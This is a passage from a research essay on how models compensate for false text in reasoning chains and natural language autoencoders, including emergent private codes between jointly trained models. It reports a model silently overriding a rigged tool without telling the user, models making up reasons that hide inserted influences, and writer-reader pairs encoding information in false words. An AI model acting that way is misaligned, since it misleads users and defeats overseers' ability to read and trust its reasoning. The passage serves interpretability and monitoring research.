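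GPT-4 often pointed out the error or redid the calculation. Claude 3 Opus did so in only 3% of the GSM8K cases with the smaller error, although it recovered in 68%. Its working usually continued without mentioning the error, then reached a number that did not follow from the preceding steps. Anyone checking such a solution can see that the steps do not add up, but there are no steps to check when a reader outputs only a prediction.

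Yee and colleagues also replaced ten characters in the text before the error with random ones, without changing the numbers. Claude 3 Opus then recovered in 99% of the GSM8K cases instead of 70%. Apparently a few typos are enough to make a model rely less on the numbers that follow. Other experiments with planted errors may be affected in the same way, since anything unusual in the planted text could make the reader more likely to compensate.

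### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Newer models are trained to write long reasoning before they give a separate final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors at the start of this reasoning in Qwen3-4B and three models of different sizes trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. The largest R1 model continued from this text and calculated that 10 eggs were left, which would earn Janet $20. In its final answer, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct figure of $18, without mentioning the earlier result.

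The R1 models recovered in this way in 55% to 77% of the GSM8K problems and made a correction within the reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected its reasoning openly in 43% of cases and recovered silently in another 20%.

A model could also get the right answer by solving the problem again from the question. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question, so the model could use only the false reasoning when it wrote its answer. In a separate test, they kept the question visible but cut off the reasoning right after the planted error. The table gives the rate of silent recovery on GSM8K.

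| Model | Original test | Question hidden | Reasoning ended at the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 12% | 81% |
| R1, 8 billion | 55% | 41% | 67% |
| R1, 14 billion | 77% | 62% | 78% |
| R1, 32 billion | 74% | 67% | 80% |

Hiding the question lowered the recovery rate for every model, so some of the recoveries probably depended on seeing it. But the largest model still recovered in 67% of cases. The false reasoning about the ducks contains 16, 3, 4 and $2, which is enough for a reader to find the mistake and redo the calculation. Strict mediation would not prevent this kind of repair, because it uses only the text itself.

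Memorization is harder to rule out. GSM8K is public, so a model may have seen the problems in training and could recognize the one about Janet's ducks from the reasoning alone. Phan and colleagues found that recovery persisted on new, unpublished problems, but they left the question visible. Hiding it on the new problems would have addressed both concerns.

To look for the mechanism inside the models, they also compared a model's average internal activity during silent recoveries with its activity during ordinary correct answers, and added the difference to the model's activity as it worked. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting the difference lowered it to just over 50%. Adding it also made the models about 5% more accurate at finding mistakes in solutions to olympiad-level problems. If a reader repairs false text, one would expect detecting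 errors and recovering from them to be linked.

However, a model that can detect an error does not always correct for it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models accurately identified unhelpful thoughts when asked about them, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. Short irrelevant thoughts distracted larger models more than smaller ones. Asking a model to check a textual state therefore does not reliably show how it uses that state to make predictions.

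Asking a model afterward what influenced its answer may be unreliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning and found that it changed their answers. When asked to explain the change, the models did not mention the inserted text in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints, and made up other reasons.

Recovery rates also vary a lot between experiments, even for the same model. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) planted single errors in solutions to competition problems. Qwen3-4B solved only 24% of these problems even after training on flawed reasoning, compared with 19% for a model without that training. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, also on competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B openly corrected 82% of the planted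 errors.

### The rigged tool

A reader can also have its own answer because it has already worked one out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's pre-release checks of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes disregarded a software tool's output when it was wrong or surprising.

In the researchers' example, a user gives the model a simple arithmetic problem and asks it to use a tool that runs code. The correct answer is 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reports 491 and does not mention that the tool gave a different number. It had been told that the user could not see the tool's output, but also that it had to report results accurately.

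The researchers first used a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity in words. The descriptions suggested that Claude had calculated 491 before using the tool and then returned to that number. They also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was wrong, but only at the point where Claude wrote 491. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

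These descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers checked them with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature of a model's internal activity contributes to an output. A feature associated with "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem, before any tool output existed. Another, associated with "ends in 92", was active on the tool's result. The model attended to both when it wrote its answer, but more strongly to its own earlier calculation.

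Claude therefore neither ignored the tool's output nor had to infer the correct number from it. The false number influenced the answer, but the correct number, which Claude already had, influenced it more. On a harder problem that Claude could not solve in advance, it might well have given the tool's answer.

Someone who judged the tool by the accuracy of Claude's answers would have concluded that it worked. The user got the right number but a false impression of what the tool had returned. This single example does not show how often Claude uses its own calculation instead of the tool's result.

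### Planted errors and natural ones

All these experiments show that readers can compensate for false text, but not how often they compensate for errors that writers make on their own. The limited evidence suggests they do so much less often.

Phan and colleagues also ran their models on GSM8K without planting errors. They report that the models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right answer in at most 1.9% of problems. This figure understates recovery, because in most problems the reasoning contained no wrong conclusion to recover from. When the reasoning did reach a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right in 7% to 11% of cases for the R1 models and 5% for Qwen3-4B. These percentages rest on few cases, but they are far below the R1 models' 55% to 77% for planted errors.

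Models most likely repair planted errors more often than natural ones because planted errors occur in problems the model can solve. Yee and colleagues planted errors only in solutions that the model had got right. A natural error usually means that the model finds the problem difficult, so a reader with the same weakness will probably miss it. This may also be why Lidayan and colleagues' models did not correct their own false summaries. A reader that is more capable than the writer might repair many more natural errors.

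Natural errors that do not affect the final answer seem to be common, at least on hard problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained one model only on valid reasoning about artificial math problems, where a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the model's correct answers still came with invalid reasoning.

In Phan and colleagues' test without planted errors, only about 0.5% of the largest R1 model's correct answers followed a wrong conclusion. The two figures measure different things, because a solution can contain an invalid step and still reach the right conclusion, perhaps because the model repaired the error later or because the answer never depended on that step. An invalid step in a solution with a right answer therefore does not always show compensation. Either way, the step would mislead someone who reads the reasoning to learn how the problem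 works.

### Reasoning that has to carry the answer

If readers get around false text by looking at the question, one remedy is to hide the question from them during training. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained models to write their reasoning with the question in view and then answer from the reasoning alone. "Markovian" means that what comes next depends only on the current state. The design applies strict mediation to a chain of thought.

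The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

*R* = ln *π*(answer | reasoning) − ln *π*₀(answer | original reasoning)

Here *π* is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct answer after reading its own reasoning, and *π*₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to that answer after reading its own reasoning. The reward is high when the new reasoning makes the correct answer much more probable. A separate penalty discourages the model from writing text that the original model would be unlikely to write.

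Viteri and colleagues compared a model that could not see the question while answering with a version that could. The last column shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model without the question lost than the version with it when they damaged the reasoning.

| Task | Before training | Question in view | Reasoning only | Extra loss from damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% | 5.3 |
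| Harder science questions (ARC) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 25.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 11.2 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | −1.5 |

Removing the question did not reduce accuracy much, except on the exam questions, and on most tasks it made the model depend more on its reasoning. This helps anyone who wants to know whether the written reasoning affects the answer.

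The result is weaker for false text than for missing text. The researchers damaged the reasoning in five ways, including deleting words, scrambling letters and replacing digits. On average, deleting words lowered the model's score by 16.4 points more without the question than with it, but for replacing digits the difference was only 0.5 points. Replacing digits is the closest of the five to planting a false statement, because the sentence stays readable and only its content changes. On the sums, the model relied heavily on the digits with or without the question, so removing the question could not make the loss much larger. Science questions contain few digits to replace. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the model would treat a readable but false sentence.

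Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their training makes the reasoning sufficient for the answer but does not guarantee that it matches how the model found the answer. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to fit. If the reasoning ends with the correct number, a reader can copy that number despite any earlier mistakes. The reader can also use the rest of the text to repair a false step, as the R1 models often did when Phan and colleagues hid the question.

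Training both roles together might still produce a private code. To check, Viteri and colleagues gave reasoning written by their Llama model to three models that had not trained with it: Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much older and smaller GPT-2. As Llama's training progressed, its reasoning also became more useful to these models for predicting the answers. This is good evidence against an elaborate code, which GPT-2 is unlikely to have deciphered. It is weaker evidence that the individual steps are true, because even GPT-2 can predict an answer by copying the final number in the reasoning.

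## Experiments in which writer and reader are trained together

A reader that never trained with its writer can ignore or repair a false sentence, but it can't have learned that the writer uses a word in an odd way. Joint training lets it learn this. The philosopher David Lewis studied this situation as a signaling game, in which one player sees how things are and sends a signal, the other acts on the signal, and both win if the action fits. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, applies Lewis's idea to pairs of language models. A signal in such a game means only what the two players have settled on, so two programs that train only with each other can settle on meanings no outsider would understand.

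*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) traces the problem back to CycleGAN, an image-translation system that researchers found in 2017 was hiding information in its output images. CycleGAN had to recover its original input from its own output, and the hidden information helped it do so, although nobody had rewarded it for hiding anything.

### How a word acquires a private use

The door from the earlier example can show how this works, with some invented arithmetic. Suppose the writer's headline is true with probability *p*, and the reader takes it in the ordinary sense with probability *q* and inverts it otherwise. A prediction is right if the headline is true and the reader is literal, or if the headline is false and the reader inverts it:

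accuracy = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

When the writer becomes slightly more truthful, accuracy changes at a rate of 2*q* − 1, which is positive if the reader is literal more than half the time and negative if it is literal less than half the time. So the writer can improve accuracy by lying more often if the reader usually inverts headlines, and the reader can improve it by inverting more often if the writer usually lies. If both learn at the same speed, the pair ends up literal when *p* + *q* starts above 1 and inverted when it starts below 1.

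| Starting point | *p* | *q* | Accuracy at the start | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both learned ordinary usage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% | Literal, 100% |
| Both learned inverted usage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 82% | Inverted, 100% |
| Truthful writer, inverting reader | 0.9 | 0.2 | 26% | Literal, 100% |
| Neither has learned anything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | Either one, by chance |

If the reader is frozen and usually literal, training cannot produce the inverted result, because *q* never falls below one half. Joint training can produce either result, depending on the starting point, and both are equally accurate. Real text has far more than two possible meanings, so a writer and reader trained together can probably go wrong in many more ways than this calculation allows.

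### From an activation to text and back

The most thoroughly studied pairs of this kind are natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and an NLA is meant to describe one of these lists in words.

Researchers don't know what an activation encodes, so they cannot grade a description of it directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents an indirect test in which a description counts as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. This case differs slightly from a textual state because the descriptions are of a model's internals rather than the outside world. It is useful here because the descriptions also include many claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check.

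Training starts with three copies of the same model. One copy, the target model, supplies the activations and never changes. The writer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the activation verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reader, or activation reconstructor, produces a new list of numbers from those paragraphs alone, so the mediation is strict.

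Write *h* for an activation, scaled to have length 1, *z* for the description and *r*(*z*) for the reconstruction. Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

*L* = E[ ‖*h* − *r*(*z*)‖² ]

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ]

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reader that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

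If the writer and reader start as plain copies of the target model, the writer produces nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut ordinary text off at random points, record the target model's activation at the last word, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to say what a model would be thinking about as it predicted the next word. Claude is given the text but not the activation, so it in effect writes a summary with some guesses about what comes next. The writer then learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reader learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The FVE at this stage is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

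Reinforcement learning follows, and the writer receives a higher reward for better reconstructions. In the same step, the reader adjusts to do better with the descriptions the writer just produced, so each adapts to the other, as in the door calculation.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty that discourages the writer from moving too far from how it was after the warm start. The penalty preserves whatever habits the warm start taught, and it keeps the writer close to ordinary English only because Claude's summaries were in English.

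The reconstruction objective alone does not keep the text meaningful. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. They have not seen this in runs with a warm start, but they think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code.

### True themes and false details

The fully trained NLAs in Anthropic's paper reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Their descriptions read like sensible English but make false claims about the source text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat throughout training.

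The false claims are mostly about details. One description of a text about Korean historical records got the subject right but falsely claimed that the text cited a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by rewriting the descriptions and giving the new versions to the same reader. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite descriptions from one released NLA, and this harmed reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting the description of a different activation.

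These tests are good evidence against a code in the choice or order of words, which would hardly survive translation into French. They are much weaker evidence against a code in the content. If a description names the wrong king, the French version names the same wrong king, and a reader that has learned what this error usually indicates can still use it.

Editing the content reveals more. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet from its first line, and the NLA's description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reader build an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two to Claude's activity. About half the time, this changed the rhyme, most often to "mouse" or "house". A reader with an entirely private vocabulary would probably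 not produce this effect, so this reader apparently takes at least some words in their ordinary sense.

Readers that were not trained with the writers can also get a lot of information from the descriptions. Lek and colleagues gave them to one such reader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and asked it about the source texts. Using descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released, it correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about features such as topic and sentiment. It picked the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

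Yet 76% to 93% of the claims in these descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. One source stated that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description, from the NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, gave his full name as Kristopher Ellis, his last name as Scott Gellell and then his full name again as Tracy Ellzell. It correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but got the name wrong. Two of the invented names sound a bit like Grizzell, so even the errors may carry some information.

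Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is to be expected from the method. Reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to pick out an activation, and a description can do that while being wrong about the activation. Similarly, a state can be sufficient for prediction without being true.

Denamganaï measured the gap on a released NLA by using its reader as a judge. The reader preferred an activation's own description to one written for a different activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, it preferred the original only 60.2% of the time (35 comparisons, standard error 6.7 points), which is hardly distinguishable from chance. However, the "true" descriptions were whatever the writer had produced, and may already have contained many false claims. The result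 is best taken to mean that the reader is barely sensitive to a change in one claim.

The evidence is less clear on whether training makes the falsehoods more common. Anthropic found that the rate stayed flat for its Claude models, but Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The difference could come from the models or from how each team judged claims. If good reconstruction depended on getting the details right, the rate should have fallen, but neither team found that it did.

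### Starting from falsehoods

If the starting point determines where a pair ends up, a warm start on false descriptions should produce a pair that reconstructs well from false text. To test this on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers used Anthropic's code but asked Claude to identify what the model would be thinking about and then write something related but entirely false instead of stating it. For a text about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. For comparison, the researchers gave a second NLA the ordinary warm start.

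Claude Opus 4.8 later graded the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. The researchers called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, because nobody could check whether it was true of the activation.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
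| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs have almost the same reconstruction score, although one makes about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. More than 99% of the claims from the NLA with an FVE of 0.68 were implausible, which nobody could tell from that score. Discussing this experiment, Lek and colleagues observe that similar reconstruction scores can go with quite different levels of plausibility.

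The door calculation predicts that a pair that starts out false stays false. It does not predict the result in the other column, where an NLA that began with mostly ordinary usage lost nearly two thirds of its plausible claims. The calculation has only two words and two meanings, so usage cannot decay gradually. Real text contains many details whose accuracy the reader does not need, and training does nothing to preserve them.

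Training removes falsehoods that are useless to the reader, but false claims that change with the input can survive. In a separate run, the researchers ended every one of Claude's summaries with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The writer learned to add the sentence, then dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was always the same, it carried no information about the activation, and it used up space in a description limited to 150 tokens, or pieces of words. When the researchers instead asked Claude to express a love of Carthage in its summaries, mentions of Carthage fell to 0.6% of descriptions within 200 rounds.

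The researchers suggest two possible explanations for why the false descriptions work so well. One is that they contain a few true fragments. Even when Claude was told to make everything false, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the activation comes from that word. The reader could rely on the quotation and ignore everything else. In support of this, an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

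The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. Claude might invent one kind of falsehood for recipes and another for sports reports, and the reader could learn to infer the subject from the kind of falsehood. Only this would be reinterpretation, since a reader that relies on a correct quotation instead is ignoring the false sentences around it.

The final-paragraph result supports the explanation based on true fragments, but not decisively. A final paragraph also describes what the last word is part of and what is likely to follow, and Claude was not trying to make it false in that run. A better test would take the finished NLA with the false start, keep the quoted last word in each description, and swap the other sentences between descriptions. If the FVE hardly changed, the reader would not have been using those sentences.

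A large part of what looks like compensation may have a simpler explanation than a private code. Reconstruction gives partial credit, so a description with the right subject and the wrong facts can still score fairly well. For example, someone who reads that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages, and takes it literally, gets their origin wrong but correctly infers that the text is about arpilleras. A false headline about a door doesn't give the reader any true information of this kind.

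### Which words carry the information?

To test what the reader relies on, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more harm than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were noisy, so the harm from deleting a single claim is only weak evidence of whether that claim is true. Still, the averages suggest that the reader relies mainly on true claims.

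Another researcher got a seemingly opposite result with an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions had no support in the source text. Replacing these specifics with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, from about 0.41. Rewriting the themes and leaving the specifics alone lowered it by only 0.072. The reader seemed to depend more on the mostly false specifics than on the themes.

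The two findings are compatible. Suppose that a description contains one true claim and nine false ones, that deleting the true claim lowers FVE by 0.05, and that deleting any one false claim lowers it by 0.02. The true claim matters more than any single false one, consistent with Anthropic's finding. But if the effects add up, deleting all nine false claims lowers FVE by 0.18, more than three times as much as deleting the true one.

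The experiments also differed in whether they deleted names or replaced them. Replacing a name removes a clue, as deleting it does, but can also mislead the reader. In one description, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and the reconstruction collapsed. A literal reader would also have gone wrong, because the swap changed the subject from maps to payments. The large loss therefore shows that the reader uses names, but not that it gives them private meanings.

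Dingeto tried to avoid this problem by changing one claim at a time and as little else as possible. With a less precise editing model, which also altered the surrounding words, the reader appeared to depend on about seven times as many claims. In descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference when changed. Dingeto regards this as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive.

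Changing whole descriptions had much larger effects. The scores below range from 0 to 1, where 0 means the reconstruction is no closer than one made for a different activation and 1 means a perfect match.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words such as "the" and "of" masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Words that carry content masked | 0.04 |

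The reader depends almost entirely on the content words as a group, and very little on any one claim. This makes sense if the details are redundant. In a description that mentions Bing Maps, Redmond and software developers, any one of the three can change and the other two will still suggest Microsoft. Changing all of them at once removes every clue, which is probably why the swap on Qwen 3.6-27B did so much damage.

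Dingeto also offers a reason for the false details. Simple decoders trained directly on the activations recovered specific facts about the text only a third as well as its general subject. Much of the detail may be missing from the activations, in which case the writer cannot report it. If an activation indicates a Korean king but not which one, the writer may name a king anyway, and the reader may learn to treat any such name as standing for the whole category. This would be a mild form of reinterpretation, and a person reading the description would take the name for a fact. This explanation fits the results so far, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

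### Rewards that reduce the falsehoods

The researcher who swapped the specifics later changed the reward. A program checked whether each name and number in a description appeared in the source text, and the writer's reward increased with the share that did. If a description mentioned Jake and 17 but only Jake appeared in the source text, the share was 0.5.

| Further training steps | Share of specifics found in the text | FVE |
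|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

The share more than tripled and the FVE did not fall. The false details were carrying information, but evidently the pair could convey it just as well with more accurate details. The program that checks names, like the support reward in Gao and colleagues' text games, never adapts to the writer, so the writer and reader cannot satisfy it with a private code.

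The check is crude, though, because it only looks for matching strings. A description of Jake robbing a bank gets full credit for "Jake" if the source mentions him anywhere. The check also requires the source text, so it can test claims about what the model has read but not about what it is planning. This experiment and the one with false starting descriptions were both reported in informal forum posts, and each used a single model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

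Lek and colleagues reduced the falsehoods without checking any facts, by changing what counts as a good reconstruction. The usual loss, which uses squared distance, gives the writer no reward for some informative descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. If a description rules out north and south, the average of the remaining directions is still zero, the same as the average of all four. A reader that has to give a single answer therefore does no better on average with this description than without it.

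Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reader a copy of the activation blurred by random noise and has it remove the noise. If the blurred copy points northeast, the true direction could be north or east, and a description that rules out north lets the reader conclude that it is east. The writer is now rewarded for including that information. The blurred copy is technically a bypass, but the experimenters control how much it reveals, and the writer is rewarded only for what the description adds.

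| Target model | Unsupported or false claims, usual reward | Unsupported or false claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were about as useful to an outside reader as before. Most of their claims were still unsupported, which is unsurprising because the new reward measures information more completely but still does not measure whether a sentence is true.

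### A private code in a toy world

Nobody knew exactly what the activation contained in any of these experiments. Dingeto built artificial worlds where this could be known. In one, every text is a short story from a fixed template, with a name, a place, an object, an activity and something the character finds at the end. A small language model learned from 120,000 such stories. Dingeto then trained an NLA on activations taken after the name, place and object but before the activity and the ending, so the activations could not contain either of the last two.

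In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. The writer's description puts her at the market with a mirror, then has her paint and find a shell. This description scores 0.94 on the same scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much the score drops when only that word changes.

| Detail | Story | Description | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
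| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reader makes little use of the one true detail and relies on three false ones. The word "paint" cannot be a poor report of what Mia did later, because the activation was recorded before the story mentioned Mia's activity. The writer and reader are using that place in the sentence to pass on other information.

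To check whether these were private conventions, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a second reader that had never seen this writer's output. In the positions where the pair had developed a code, the original reader depended on 53% to 89% of the words, and the new reader on only 8% to 23%. The new reader used the true details about as much as the original reader did, which suggests it was not just a worse reader overall. This pattern appeared in all five runs with the standard training, across two kinds of story.

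This is the clearest case of reinterpretation in these experiments, and it arose without any reward for secrecy. The pair had a warm start on correct descriptions, so a truthful start does not guarantee a truthful result. One likely reason the code appeared so reliably here, when the tests on Anthropic's NLAs found little sign of one, is that a model trained only on template stories has seen very little ordinary usage. In those stories "market" is just one of twelve places, so using the word for a forest conflicts with very little that the model has learned. A model trained on a large part of the internet would have to overcome many established associations.

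The code also depended on how easily the writer could find the correct details in the activation. Dingeto trained new versions of the story model so that a simple decoder could read the name, place and object from the activation. NLAs for these models reported all three correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. The writer still invented the activity and the ending, but the reader ignored them.

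The result was less clear-cut in a larger test with Pythia-160M, a small language model. The model had learned from ordinary text, so the words in its descriptions already had established meanings. With the standard training, its NLA's reader depended on 48% of the content words in the descriptions, but only 6% of those words were true of the source text. When Dingeto made selected words easier to decode from the activations, 44% were true, but the reader still relied on many false ones. Learning from ordinary text is therefore not enough to keep a jointly trained pair's descriptions true, at least in a model this small.

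## Distribution shift as a test that breaks compensating errors

Two errors often cancel because of some regularity in the training data, such as a high share of locked doors or a reliable log. When the regularity changes, the errors stop cancelling and the predictions go wrong, as happened when researchers used the climate model CESM2 to simulate the last ice age.

A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it later receives. Such a shift is a practical test of a textual state because the experimenter only has to score the predictions, without knowing whether the state is true. The meaning of the scores depends on which regularity has changed.

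### Three changes to the door example

In the training data, 80 of every 100 doors are locked and the log entry is right in 95 cases. The headline is always true for the literal pair and always false for the other three pairs. An experimenter could change three things:

- the base rate, by moving to a building where only 20% of the doors are locked
- a side cue, by moving to a building where people neglect the log, so that its entries are right only half the time
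- the writer's error pattern, by reversing every headline, so that false ones become true and true ones become false

| Pair | Training | 20% of doors locked | Log right half the time | Headlines reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ignoring | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Repairing | 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Reinterpreting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The ignoring reader always predicts "locked", so its accuracy is the share of doors that are locked. The repairing reader is exactly as accurate as the log.

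A shift can also separate readers that had the same score in training. If 20 out of 100 headlines are false, a literal reader scores 80%, the same as the ignoring reader. In a building with few locked doors, the ignoring reader would drop to 20%, while the literal reader would still score 80% if the writer's error rate is the same for locked and unlocked doors.

The reinterpreting pair scores 100% in both new buildings, just like the literal pair, as the relabeling proof implies. Reversing the headlines does not separate the two either, because both then score zero. The literal pair fails because its headlines have become false, and the reinterpreting pair fails because its headlines have become true. To tell the pairs apart, someone would have to compare the headlines with the doors.

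An incomplete code is easier to catch. Suppose the training data contained only doors, and 10 of 100 new cases are garage shutters. If the writer describes the shutters correctly but the reader still inverts those headlines, the pair gets those 10 cases wrong and its accuracy falls to 90%.

Real shifts are more complicated than the one in the table. The repairing reader keeps its 95% accuracy in a building with few locked doors only if the log is equally reliable for locked and unlocked ones. If all five of the log's errors in training were about unlocked doors, it was correct for only 15 of those 20. With the same error rates in the new building, the log would be correct for 60 of the 80 unlocked doors and all 20 locked ones, so the reader's accuracy would fall to 80%.

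### Natural and designed shifts

In the designed shifts in the table, an experimenter changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. A natural shift includes everything that differs when a system moves to a new place or a new year. If a system trained in offices moves to a hospital, fewer doors may be locked, staff may neglect the log, and the writer's camera may have a worse view. If the pair then scores 50%, the cause could be a repairing reader with a useless log, an ignoring reader in a building where half the doors are locked, or a literal reader with a writer that is wrong half the time.

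Designed shifts avoid this confusion, but researchers can only design one for a regularity they already suspect. A natural shift can break a regularity that nobody had noticed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of both from image recognition. Some tests add artificial noise to ordinary pictures, while others use new pictures collected in a different way.

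### Equally accurate models that fail differently

D'Amour and colleagues wanted to explain why models with the same test scores often behave very differently in use. Write *f* for a model and ℓ for a measure of how bad a single prediction is. The usual test estimates the average

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

over inputs *X* and correct answers *Y* from the same source as the training data. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same *R*. If some of them would fail after a shift and others would not, the procedure may return either kind, because its only measure of success does not distinguish them.

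To detect underspecification, they trained the same kind of model several times, varying only something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set its starting point. Then they compared the models on stress tests, which examine behavior that the usual test misses. Large differences between the models indicate underspecification. They found evidence of it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The models are old now, but the argument does not depend on their age.

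If all the models fail in the same way, the training data are a more likely cause. One program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the pictures did not show, so the most accurate model for those pictures had to use the ink. That model would fail on patients no doctor had examined, even if researchers retrained it many times on the same pictures.

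The same procedure would work for some textual states. Suppose the log entry had been right in all 100 training cases, so that literal and repairing pairs both scored 100%. An experimenter could train ten pairs and then make the log useless. If six still scored 100% and four dropped to 50%, the four had been relying on the log. But if five of the ten pairs had learned a complete private code and five were literal, all ten would score 100%, and the experimenter couldn't tell the two kinds apart by their scores.

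### A forecast that is 3 degrees too low

Suppose a textual state reports the temperature at a weather station, and the reader predicts what the station's thermometer will show. In winter the state overstates the temperature by 5 degrees, and the reader has learned to subtract 5, so the predictions are right. In summer the state overstates the temperature by only 2 degrees. The reader still subtracts 5, so its predictions are 3 degrees too low.

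The state overstates the temperature by *b*, and the reader subtracts *c*. The prediction error is therefore *b* − *c*, which is 0 in winter and −3 in summer. Many combinations of *b* and *c* produce these two differences, so someone who sees only the predictions can't tell how large each error is.

| What happened | *b* in winter | *c* in winter | *b* in summer | *c* in summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
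| Compensation broke down | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| The writer went wrong | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| The reader went wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Both changed | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

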